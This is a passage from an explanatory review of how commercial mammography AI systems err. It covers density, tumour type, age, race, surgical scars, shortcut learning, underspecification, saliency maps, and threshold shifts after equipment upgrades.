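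Much of the disagreement over in situ cancers comes from the threshold. A threshold of 6 is very lenient, because nearly half of the Swedish examinations scored 6 or higher. Only 55% of the in situ cancers scored 10, the same share that the tomosynthesis software flagged at Emory. With only 11 cancers, the exact match is a coincidence, but the two studies are compatible.

How well these systems detect cancers with calcifications probably also depends on the type of calcification. Amorphous calcifications were among the features of the cancers that Lunit's software missed in Korea, but the software did best on HER2-positive cancers, which often have calcifications.

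### Dense breasts

Radiologists grade breast density from A (almost entirely fat) to D (extremely dense). At Emory, the software's sensitivity was 73% in grade A, 77% in B, 71% in C and 62% in D, and its AUC fell steadily from 0.95 in A to 0.87 in D. The drop to 0.90 in grade C was small but statistically significant. Grade D had only 51 cancers, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% to 76%.

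Song's study and the 2020 Swedish study also found dense tissue around many of the missed cancers, but several smaller studies did not. All eight misses in the enriched cohort of 220 women were in breasts of grade A or B. This is only weak evidence against a weakness in dense breasts, because just 15 of the 95 cancers were in dense breasts, and eight misses picked at random would all fall outside that group about one time in four. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* reports a slightly higher AUC in dense breasts (0.99) than in others (0.96), from 15 cancers in all. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by density, age or race among 202 women who went on to have a biopsy, but this sample is also too small to rule one out.

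A much larger study seems to show good results in dense breasts. Mansour, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence*, ran Insight MMG on 3,300 women in Egypt, all with breasts of grade C or D. The software detected 88% of 2,169 cancers and missed 254. That is higher than the 73% sensitivity at Emory, even though the researchers counted only scores above 50 out of 100 as cancer, while the company advises a cut-off of 10. Sensitivity was probably higher because the cancers were easier to see. The study included women who came for diagnosis as well as for screening, and a third of the breasts had cancer. It also had no women with fatty breasts for comparison, so it can't show whether density made the software worse.

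Dense breast tissue makes cancers harder for radiologists to detect too, so software's poor performance in dense breasts doesn't prove that it is worse than radiologists. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which covers 89,855 Korean women with an average age of 43.5, Lunit's software and the radiologists had similar overall sensitivities. The study included only 143 cancers across the four density grades.

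### The healthy women

To find out what causes false alarms, Martiniussen and colleagues studied 120 cancer-free examinations that Lunit's software and the Norwegian model had both placed among the most suspicious 5%. Calcifications alone explained 72% of the marks by Lunit's software and 68% of those by the Norwegian model, compared with 25% of the high-scoring cancers. About three-quarters of the harmless calcifications were amorphous. None of the 120 examinations showed a spiculated mass. Breast density was grade D in 11% of them, compared with 3% of the examinations with cancer.

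Part of the problem seems to be that most commercial systems do not use a woman's earlier mammograms. The two reviewing radiologists had earlier images for half of the 120 examinations and classed 93% of these as normal. Without earlier images, they classed 58% as normal and most of the rest as probably benign. A cluster of specks that has not changed for years is much less worrying than a new one, but the two may look alike on a single examination. The reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made them more relaxed in both halves. The sample also included only examinations that two radiologists had originally scored as normal, so it leaves out the harmless findings that both people and software flag.

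In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined which healthy women a commercial system flags. They ran the system on tomosynthesis examinations from 4,855 women at Duke University, none of whom developed breast cancer in the following two years, so every flag was a false positive. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer AI* reports that they chose the women to include large numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the system flagged women aged 71 to 80 more often and women aged 41 to 50 less often.

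HealthDay's *Patient Characteristics Linked to Performance of AI Algorithm for DBT* gives odds ratios for false positives of 1.5 for Black women and 0.7 for Asian women, compared with White women. If the system flagged 10% of healthy White women, it would flag about 14% of healthy Black women and 7% of healthy Asian women. Martiniussen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that false positives are also more likely in dense breasts.

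The Emory results do not show the same pattern. Lunit's software flagged 7% of cancer-free examinations in both Black and White women, and 8% in Asian women. Its sensitivity was 71% in Black women and 77% in White women. Brown-Mulry and colleagues describe performance as robust across races, and the AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92 support that description. But with more than 600 cancers in each group, a six-point gap in sensitivity would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The gap is worth checking in other data, although with so many subgroups compared, it may still be due to chance.

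Differences between groups can also come from another characteristic that varies with race or age. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that neither race nor age predicted a research model's false positives after adjustment for other characteristics.

The software tends to miss fewer cancers in older women but flag more healthy ones. At Emory, it found 81% of cancers in women aged 75 and over and 71% in women under 50, but it also flagged 12% of the healthy older women and only 5% of the younger ones. The AUCs were similar (0.91 and 0.93), so the software was no better at telling cancer from normal tissue in older women. Their scores were higher overall, so more of them passed the fixed threshold, whether or not they had cancer. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, three systems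 all performed better in women over 70 than in women in their forties.

### Scars and biopsy clips

Surgery leaves scars that can look like cancer, and after a needle biopsy doctors often leave a small metal or gel marker, called a clip, in the breast. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined how well Transpara 1.7.4 performed with both in 24,427 women at Johns Hopkins University. Of these, 2,647 had had breast surgery and another 2,493 had a clip but had not had surgery.

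The software put 5.9% of cancer-free women who had had breast surgery and 6.2% of those with a clip into its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% of those with neither. In some of these cases, it had marked the clip or old scar as suspicious. As a result, among women in the highest risk category, about one in twenty of those with a scar or clip had cancer, compared with about one in seven of those with neither.

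Age might explain some of the increase after surgery, because those women were on average eight years older than the women with neither surgery nor a clip. It can't explain much of the increase with clips, because the age difference there was only two years. But women who once needed a biopsy may have more benign lumps and calcifications than other women, and the study did not examine the images for these.

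When the middle risk category also counted as a flag, sensitivity hardly differed between groups. It was about 92% in unaltered breasts and 90% both after surgery and with a clip. Those last two groups had only 21 and 20 cancers, so a true sensitivity of 70% in either would still fit the data. The software can place at most two marks on each image, and Ambinder and colleagues suggest that scars and clips might use them up before it marks a cancer. It marked the cancer itself in 87% of cases in unaltered breasts and 80% to 81% in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

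Across all three groups, 18 women had an interval cancer. The software had given eight of them a low score and the other ten a medium or high score, but it marked the right place in only three of those ten. In those three cases, the radiologist had seen the mark and decided not to recall the woman. Ten of the 18 women had neither surgery nor a clip, so these numbers describe interval cancers in general and are not evidence that the software performs especially poorly after surgery.

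In a 2021 study of 429 Swedish interval cancers, Lång and colleagues found that 14% of the women had had breast surgery and wondered whether surgery raised the risk of a missed cancer. They had no figures for women without cancer. At Johns Hopkins, 11% of all screened women had had surgery, and those women were no more likely than others to have cancer. The Swedish figure is therefore not obviously high, though the two populations differ.

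### Between 5% and 78% of interval cancers

A 2026 review in the *Journal of Breast Imaging*, led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected retrospective studies of how many interval cancers software could have found on the previous mammogram. The estimates ranged from about 5% to 78%, according to Green Prophet, an online news site. The reviewers attributed the range to differences in products, screening intervals, imaging and definitions of an interval cancer.

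Even with the same women, images and software, the share of interval cancers found can depend heavily on how "found" is defined. Lång and colleagues reported that a third of their 429 interval cancers scored 10, a threshold that flags about 10% of all screened women. The share falls to 19% if the software must also mark the correct place and radiologists must be able to see something there in hindsight. With those requirements, it falls further to 11% at a threshold that flags about 4% of women, and to 5% at one that flags 1%.

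A high score before a diagnosis does not always mean that the software detected a tumour. The review cites a study in which 23% of women with an interval cancer had the highest score three screening rounds before diagnosis, and 39% had it at the last round. Many of these tumours were probably too small to see at the earliest examination, or did not yet exist, so the software may have responded to general features of breasts at higher risk.

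### Where the studies agree

| Feature | Linked to more errors | Little or no link, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small tumours: misses | Song and colleagues; van Winkel and colleagues; *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* | Lång and colleagues (2020): three of seven misses measured 20 mm |
| Dense breasts: misses | Song and colleagues; Brown-Mulry and colleagues; Lång and colleagues (2020) | Three small studies |
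| Dense breasts: false positives | Martiniussen and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Brown-Mulry and colleagues: 7% to 8% in grades B, C and D |
| Calcifications: misses | Brown-Mulry and colleagues; Song and colleagues, for amorphous specks | Lång and colleagues (2020), at a lenient threshold; *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* |
| Calcifications: false positives | Martiniussen and colleagues, for two systems; Brown-Mulry and colleagues | None of these studies |
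| Older women: false positives | Nguyen and colleagues; Brown-Mulry and colleagues | *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, after adjustment |
| Black women: false positives | Nguyen and colleagues | Brown-Mulry and colleagues: same rate as in White women |
| Surgery or clips: false positives | Ambinder and colleagues | No second study |

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because so many of them used Lunit's products. Song and colleagues and van Winkel and colleagues both tested Insight MMG, so their agreement about small tumours may partly reflect how that one product behaves. There is better evidence that calcifications cause false positives, since Martiniussen and colleagues found this in two systems from different developers. But they chose examinations that both systems had scored high,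 which favours errors the systems share.

### From a list of features to a prediction

Radiologists can't use the table as a warning list, for example by taking extra care with small or hormone-receptor-positive tumours. Nobody knows a tumour's receptors, grade or type until a pathologist has examined it, and nobody can measure a tumour that neither the radiologist nor the software has noticed. Song, van Winkel and their colleagues started from women known to have cancer, so their findings describe missed cancers but can't be used to work out which of ten thousand unflagged women has one.

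Even with the pathology report, the features predict misses poorly. At Emory, the software did worst on non-invasive cancers, yet it flagged 248 of the 454. Predicting a miss for every non-invasive cancer would have been wrong in most cases, and would have overlooked the 160 invasive cancers that the software also missed. The same prediction for cancers with calcifications would have been wrong in 412 of 627 cases.

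More detailed descriptions might do better, but as with the ten yes-or-no factors, there are too few cancers to test them. Brown-Mulry and colleagues counted 215 different combinations of race, ethnicity, density, cancer type and main imaging findings among their 1,368 cancers. When they added the subtypes of masses and calcifications, almost every cancer was unique. The smaller studies each have 7, 8, 13 or 15 misses, too few to test even one combination. Researchers also can't compare factors that nobody recorded. Ambinder and colleagues had no data on how many clips a woman had or whether she had received radiotherapy, and none of these studies examines how exposure and image quality contribute to the errors.

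The findings also become outdated quickly. Transpara 1.4.0 missed seven cancers in the Swedish study, and the company had already reached version 1.6.0 when Lång and colleagues published the results.

Density, age and surgical history are more useful for prediction, because a clinic can know them before anyone reads the mammogram. But a higher miss rate in a group does not necessarily mean that an unflagged woman in that group is more likely to have cancer. At Emory, the software missed about 38% of the cancers in grade D breasts and 23% in grade B, but screening had found fewer cancers in grade D (5.6 per 1,000 examinations, against 9.4 in grade B). As a result, about 2.3 per 1,000 unflagged examinations in grade D had one of these cancers, compared with 2.4 per 1,000 in grade B. The true figure for grade D is probably somewhat higher, because dense tissue also hides cancers from the radiologists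 whose findings served as the reference. On these numbers, though, a second look at unflagged examinations would find about as many missed cancers per thousand in grade D as in grade B.

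## Why can the errors not be worked out from the model or its training data?

Researchers found all the weaknesses described so far by running a system on mammograms from women whose outcomes they already knew. Inspecting the system itself would be quicker. But although its developers have the program code, the numbers inside the network and the training images, they have no method for working out from these which women's cancers the system will miss.

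### Anything that goes with cancer

Training adjusts a network until its scores fit the labels on the training images, usually "cancer" or "no cancer". Any pattern that is more common under one label than the other improves the fit, even if it has nothing to do with disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from dermatology. A skin cancer program approved in Europe had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma, because doctors draw these marks around spots that already worry them. In an external test, its false-positive rate rose by 40%.

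In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues looked for shortcuts in mammograms. With funding from the company Whiterabbit AI, they trained networks on about 120,000 examinations from Washington University in St. Louis and 17,000 from a British research database. One possible shortcut was the view marker, the letters or symbols in the corner of a mammogram that identify the breast and the angle.

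To test whether a network could exploit the markers, Tsue and colleagues deleted the breast from every image and trained a network on what was left. It should have done no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. It came close on the British images, with 0.542, but reached 0.691 on the US images. In the US archive, 2.6% of the training images without a marker came from women with cancer, compared with 1.2% of those with one. Based on the published image counts, using only the presence or absence of a marker would give an AUC of about 0.59, so the network probably also used differences in how the markers looked. Tsue and colleagues blanked out everything outside the breast before training any more networks.

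### The AUC paradox

The next network had an AUC of 0.838 on the US test images and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 when the researchers pooled the two sets. One would expect the pooled figure to lie between the other two. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox.

Suppose clinic A screens ten women, two of whom have cancer, and clinic B screens ten women, eight of whom have cancer. If each woman with cancer is paired with each woman without it at the same clinic, the software gives the woman with cancer the higher score in three-quarters of the pairs at each clinic. It also gives every woman at clinic B a higher score than any woman at clinic A.

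| Woman with cancer | Woman without cancer | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | Clinic A | 2 × 8 = 16 | 12 |
| Clinic B | Clinic B | 8 × 2 = 16 | 12 |
| Clinic B | Clinic A | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 |
| Clinic A | Clinic B | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Both clinics together | | 100 | 88 |

The AUC is 0.75 at each clinic and 0.88 when the two are pooled. The increase comes from the 64 pairs that match a woman with cancer at clinic B with a healthy woman at clinic A. The software gets all of these right just by giving higher scores to women at clinic B. A program that recognised only the clinic, and gave everyone there the same score, would be useless at either clinic but would have a pooled AUC of 0.80 if ties count as half right.

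The real data had the same imbalance. The British database contains many extra cancers, so 31.4% of its screening examinations in the test set had cancer, compared with 0.9% of the US ones. As a result, about 77% of the pairs in the pooled set consisted of a British woman with cancer and an American woman without it. The network generally gave British images higher scores, whether or not they showed cancer. The two sources are also easy to tell apart. A network trained to do so had an AUC of 0.954.

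Tsue and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each source separately, or making cancer equally common in all of them before pooling. Pooling can also make a system look worse than it is if images from the source with fewer cancers get higher scores.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

To measure how much the network depended on the source, the researchers compared how well it separated British cancers from healthy American women, where higher British scores help, with how well it separated US cancers from healthy British women, where they hurt. The two AUCs differed by 0.367. Judging from the other published figures, they were roughly 0.98 and 0.61. The researchers could also identify the source from the values inside the cancer network, with an AUC of 0.872.

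Training a new network on equal shares of cancers from the two sources, and equal shares of healthy women, shrank the gap to 0.092. The AUC rose to 0.861 on the US images and 0.918 on the British ones, but the pooled AUC fell to 0.920, so a developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have kept the worse network.

Another shortcut came from diagnostic mammograms, which women have because of a symptom or an earlier finding. At the US hospital, 10.2% of these examinations showed cancer, so a network could improve its predictions by recognising which examinations were diagnostic. Leaving them out of training raised the AUC on US screening examinations from 0.861 to 0.882, but the test set had only 102 cancers from such screening examinations, and the improvement could be due to chance. It also meant discarding 3,848 of the 9,122 cancers available for training.

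The final network was still biased between two Hologic scanners, and tended to give higher scores to images from the newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, than to images from the older Selenia. Cancer was more common among the Dimensions images in both countries (1.2% against 0.3% in the US test set, and 64% against 30% in the British one). With a single threshold, the network would probably flag more healthy women at a clinic with the newer machine. Tsue and colleagues could not balance the scanners during training because the US data included too few cancers from the older one.

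Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. After the researchers balanced the two sources, the scanner became slightly easier to identify from the values inside the network (the AUC rose from 0.669 to 0.723). A network might also use an image feature that has no name and appears in no database, which the researchers could not have checked for.

### Same data, different networks

Better training data would reduce the problem of shortcuts, but it would not determine what the network learns. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 3 and 7 over 4 and 6. Training is similar, because a network has far more adjustable numbers than the data can determine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that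 do equally well on ordinary test data.

If every cancerous mass in a training set had both a blurred edge and a bright centre, one network might respond to the edge and another to the centre. Both would pass a test on similar images. Their results would differ only for a woman whose tumour had one feature without the other.

Training starts from random numbers, which can determine the solution it reaches. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten had similar AUCs on the ordinary test set, but their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The smaller number of these photographs did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks showed nearly the same relation between score and actual disease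 on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different relations on the new one.

The effect was larger with everyday photographs. Fifty networks that differed only in their random numbers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the photographs heavily, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on normal photographs barely predicted how it would rank on the pixelated ones. A larger model, pre-trained on about 300 million images, was more accurate but had the same problem.

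With the bias that Tsue and colleagues found, the training data reward a shortcut, so every network trained on them should tend to learn it. A table of the data can reveal that risk. With underspecification, by contrast, several solutions fit the data equally well. Ten networks for skin conditions, again identical except for their random starting values, varied in their accuracy on different skin types, so some would have appeared fairer than others. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because random variation could explain much of it.

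D'Amour and colleagues did not test mammography systems. The two versions of Transpara that flagged different interval cancers are only loosely comparable, since the company presumably changed more than the random numbers. But the argument doesn't depend on the type of image. If it holds for mammography, even someone with all the training images and the complete code could not work out which cancers a particular network misses, because the same images and code could have produced a different network, so they would have to test the one on sale. D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests aimed at specific requirements, such as measuring accuracy in each subgroup, using images from another camera, or changing one detail in an image to see whether the score changes.

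### Fine detail outside the suspicious area

Radiologists might still be able to anticipate a network's mistakes if it used the same signs of cancer as they do. Makino and colleagues tested this by blurring mammograms. Blurring removes fine detail, such as sharp edges and tiny specks, and leaves broad areas of light and dark. If a reader performs worse on the blurred images, either the reader was using the lost detail or the images' unfamiliar look interfered.

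Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations from New York University. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe, chosen at random, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate their answers at the other eight levels. Five networks, trained from different random starting values, scored every examination at every level.

For calcifications, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at separating cancers from other breasts, so the researchers could not conclude that the radiologists and networks used different features. For soft tissue lesions, blurring made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists. The radiologists would have noticed most of the levels of blur, so an inability to see the change does not fully explain this difference.

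However, the original networks had come to depend on fine detail that was not necessary for the task. New networks that the researchers trained on blurred images distinguished breasts with soft tissue cancers from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images.

Seven radiologists then marked up to three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions did less harm. The networks were evidently using detail scattered across the breast, in places the radiologists did not consider suspicious.

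The results were similar with two network designs, but the 720 examinations included only 30 cancers that were clearly soft tissue lesions. The researchers had to combine masses, asymmetries and distortions into one group, so nobody knows whether the finding applies equally to all three. If they had also combined soft tissue lesions with calcifications, the difference between radiologists and networks would have disappeared.

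It is also unclear what the scattered detail is. In a preprint of the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called it spurious and suggested that networks rely on the borders of lesions, which dense tissue often hides. They did not test that idea, and the published paper makes neither claim. Some of the detail might be a real sign of disease. In the opposite experiment, reported in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 radiologists mammograms without the coarse content. At some filter settings, the radiologists became better at picking out apparently normal mammograms from women who developed cancer two to three years later.

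Whichever explanation is right, a radiologist who looks at a soft tissue lesion can't reliably guess how a network will score it, because part of the score may come from elsewhere in the image.

### What a heat map shows

Many developers and researchers hope to solve this problem with heat maps, also called saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most influenced a network's score. According to *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, heat maps are the most common way to explain such systems.

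One way to make a heat map is to blur a small window of the mammogram, record how far the score falls, and repeat this across the breast. The popular Grad-CAM method instead uses the network's internal values. It calculates how strongly the score depends on each pattern in the last convolutional layer, then combines the locations of those patterns into a map, giving more weight to the patterns that affect the score most. The marks that products such as Transpara put on a mammogram are different from heat maps because they do not explain why a region scored high.

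*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince the user, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its result. A heat map centred on a tumour is plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the score had come from a view marker. Researchers usually measure plausibility by how well the map overlaps with an expert's outline of the abnormality, as *Evaluating Explainability* describes. Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has an independent record of how the network reached its score to check the map against.

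Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies published up to January 2026. Five offered only examples of explanations that looked convincing. Seven measured the quality of the explanations on their own data, and two on data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. Studies that presented a network's built-in attention maps as the explanation often lacked rigorous tests of whether the maps reflected how the network reached its output.

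The review also describes a comparison of three heat map methods. The hottest point fell on the lesion in only 30% to 41% of cases, and the figures were almost the same for cancers that the network had classified correctly. Checking only the location can't show whether the maps were wrong or whether they were right and the network was using something outside the lesion, as in the blurring experiment.

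In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested both location and faithfulness on 1,345 images of cancers. To test faithfulness, he replaced the pixels that a map marked as most important with values estimated from their neighbours, then separately replaced the least important pixels in the same way. In 94% to 99% of images, the score fell more when he replaced the pixels marked as most important. The maps therefore contain some information about the networks.

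The hottest points on the heatmaps were still unreliable guides to the cancer. With Grad-CAM, they fell on or close to 58% of the cancers in fatty breasts and 44% of those in dense breasts. About half of that difference came from the mix of cases, mainly because more of the cancers in dense breasts were calcifications. Jaheen also replaced the cancers with surrounding tissue and found that the networks' scores depended less on the cancer in dense breasts. When he retrained the networks from other random starting values, the adjusted gap between dense and fatty breasts varied as much between starting values as between network designs. This is a small sign of underspecification in mammography. But the images were scans of old X-ray films, and all of them showed a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the results may not apply to screening.

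*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested whether heat maps marked the abnormality, changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, and stayed consistent across repeated training runs and different network designs. No heat map method passed all the tests.

Heat maps are least helpful for missed cancers. When a system scores an examination as normal, it may have no suspicious region to highlight. In the breast MRI examples from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), most methods highlighted the tumour when there was one, but their maps varied more when there was no lesion. The maps for a missed cancer might well look like those for an image with no lesion.

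*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) objects that even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows where the network found its evidence but not how the network used it. A bright patch over a cluster of calcifications would look the same whether the network had responded to their shape, number or brightness. Only some of these explanations would help anyone predict the next mistake.

### Networks designed to be understood

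The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers of high-stakes systems should build models that people can follow from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two reasons. A separate explanation can only approximate the model, because an explanation that matched it perfectly could replace it. Opaque models are also generally no more accurate than well-designed interpretable ones.

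Underspecification supports this argument. If many networks fit the data equally well, some may be much easier to understand than others, and a developer can look for one of those. D'Amour and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could require a network to use sensible features without making it less accurate on ordinary tests.

Six of the 14 studies in the review by Pesapane and colleagues used networks of this kind. Some compare parts of a mammogram with examples learned in training, so a radiologist can see which examples led to the score. Others first search the whole image and then examine a few patches in detail. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* offers indirect support, because networks trained to locate abnormalities did much better than heat maps added afterwards.

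The evidence that such designs make errors predictable is weak. GMIC, the review's main example of a network that selects patches, is also the main network in the blurring experiment. It shows which patches it selected, yet fine detail outside the suspicious regions still affected its scores. In another study in the review, an interpretable network became less accurate at some tasks at outside hospitals, even though it continued to respond to the relevant parts of lesions there.

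The claim that making a model interpretable does not reduce its accuracy is also about machine learning in general. Mammography is a difficult case for this claim because some signs of cancer are tiny, others have no clear outline, and radiologists combine several images to reach a decision.

### What disclosure would change

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial system in the way that Tsue and colleagues examined their own. Clinics usually get the scores and marks, but not the network or a detailed description of the training data. Even Transpara's look-up table for examination scores is proprietary. Academic data can be closed too, and New York University does not make the mammograms from the blurring experiment public. The checks described above need different kinds of access:

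| Check | What an outside researcher would need |
|---|---|
| How common cancer was in the training images from each clinic and scanner | Counts from the developer |
| Whether healthy women get higher scores on one scanner than on another | The software and local examinations |
| Whether scores depend on fine detail or on areas outside the lesion | The software, and a way to run altered images through it |
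| Whether the network's internal values reveal the scanner | The network itself |
| How much networks with different random starting values disagree | The training images and code, or the developer's own results |

Publishing the counts would be easy, would reveal hardly anything about individual patients, and would help clinics decide what to test. In the training data of Tsue and colleagues, 4,080 of the screening cancers came from the older scanner and 1,194 from the newer one, which suggests that the network would be more accurate on the older one. Its AUC was in fact higher on the older scanner, at 0.925 compared with 0.860 on the newer one in the US, and 0.919 compared with 0.882 in Britain. The differences could be due to chance, because the US test set had only 14 cancers from the older scanner and the British one only 56 from the newer.

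Researchers could investigate individual errors if they had access to the network. Lång and colleagues could not explain why an early version of Transpara gave low scores to six clearly visible cancers. With access, they could have removed parts of each image and tracked how the network's internal values changed. This might have explained those six misses, but it would not necessarily have let them predict others.

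Some errors would remain unknown even if companies published everything. Anyone with the network can calculate its score for a given mammogram, but to find the cancers it misses, they also need to know which women had cancer, and the network does not contain that information. If researchers one day find a compact and accurate description of how a network produces its scores, they will still have to compare it with the cancers that occur in real women, including rare kinds that were not in the training images.

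## What happens when a system moves to a new clinic, or the equipment or software is updated?

A test on one clinic's archive measures how a system performs with the women, machines and software at that clinic. Any of these can differ elsewhere, or change later in the same place. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and the images it has to process in use. In a study from north-east Scotland, such a shift led a commercial system to flag almost half of the women screened.

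### The Scottish threshold

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia 2.0.1, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. They used stored images, so the software did not affect anyone's care. The radiologists had recalled 5.0% of the women.

Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron had set the recall threshold at 0.1117 before the study. The researchers kept 45,444 of the examinations for the final test. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 21,929 of the women in this test, or 48.3%.

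The software was still good at telling cancers from normal breasts, with an AUC of 0.95, and it flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The problem was the threshold, which was too low for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five of the Scottish machines. But it had evaluated the software only on an older model, never on the Selenia Dimensions used in Scotland.

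The researchers then gave Kheiron more than 16,000 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate, they found a jump on four of the five machines, each at a different date. The image files showed why: engineers had upgraded the software on the X-ray machines from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Nobody had changed Mia itself, but it would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

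The upgrade did not worsen the radiologists' performance. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after, and specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after.

The preset threshold was badly wrong for these machines from the start, so the upgrade can't be the whole explanation for the original 48%. The threshold flagged 26,671 of the 55,916 examinations, but only 10,256 examinations came after the upgrade. Even if it flagged all of those, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones.

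Kheiron finally set one threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The company needed images of 35 more cancers to set the second threshold reliably, because so few women had been diagnosed with cancer after the upgrade. With both thresholds, the recall rate of Kheiron's system fell to 13.0%. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers, 21 fewer than before, and about 16,000 fewer healthy women. That is roughly 760 fewer healthy women flagged for each additional cancer missed. The system still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, who recalled 5.4% and found 261 of the cancers.

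The study tested one product in one service, and two of the researchers worked for Kheiron. The company supplied the thresholds, but university data scientists measured the results in a secure database that Kheiron could not access.

### How a small shift flags hundreds of women

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and flags every score of 0.30 or more. An upgrade to the X-ray machine then raises all the scores by the same amount.

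| Score before the upgrade | Women without cancer | Women with cancer | Flagged before | Flagged if scores rise by 0.10 | Flagged if scores rise by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | 40 | 8 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| 0.10 to 0.19 | 290 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 291 |
| Below 0.10 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 48 | 109 | 400 |

Raising every score by 0.20 increases the share of women flagged from 4.8% to 40%. The women's ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change. Flags increase so quickly because most healthy women have low scores, and each further rise moves a larger group of them above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would restore exactly the original 48 flags. Real shifts are less regular, but the Scottish thresholds show that scores there rose considerably after the upgrade.

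A drop in scores would be more dangerous than a rise. The system would flag fewer mammograms and raise fewer false alarms, which might look like an improvement. The missed cancers would only become apparent months or years later.

Comparing only AUCs can miss such shifts. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) ran Transpara 1.6 on 17,777 examinations from one European institution that used both Siemens and Hologic machines. The AUC was 0.93 for Siemens and 0.92 for Hologic, and they concluded that the software's accuracy did not depend on the manufacturer. But at the same threshold of 10, sensitivity was 90.1% for Siemens and 81.8% for Hologic, while specificity was 86.4% for Siemens and 89.7% for Hologic.

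The gap in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because it compares 73 of 81 cancers detected with 27 of 33. Chance can't explain the gap in specificity, because that comparison included more than 17,000 healthy women. The software flagged about 136 of every 1,000 healthy women on the Siemens machines and 103 of every 1,000 on the Hologic ones.

Differences between the women might explain some of that difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a similar difficulty in a Norwegian study from August 2026. Transpara 2.1 put 6.7% of 100,000 Hologic examinations in its highest density class, but only 3.3% of 100,000 Siemens examinations. The two makes of machine were in different centres, and more of the women examined on Hologic machines lived in cities, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the equipment.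 The Scottish upgrade is better evidence on this point because the machines' software changed while the service, the machines and the kind of women invited stayed the same.

### Four manufacturers in two countries

The main evidence that a system can cope with different equipment comes from a study of the same product. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran Mia 2.0 on 275,900 examinations from 2009 to 2019. The images came from Hologic machines in Leeds, GE machines in Nottingham, Siemens machines in Lincolnshire and IMS Giotto machines at four sites in Hungary.

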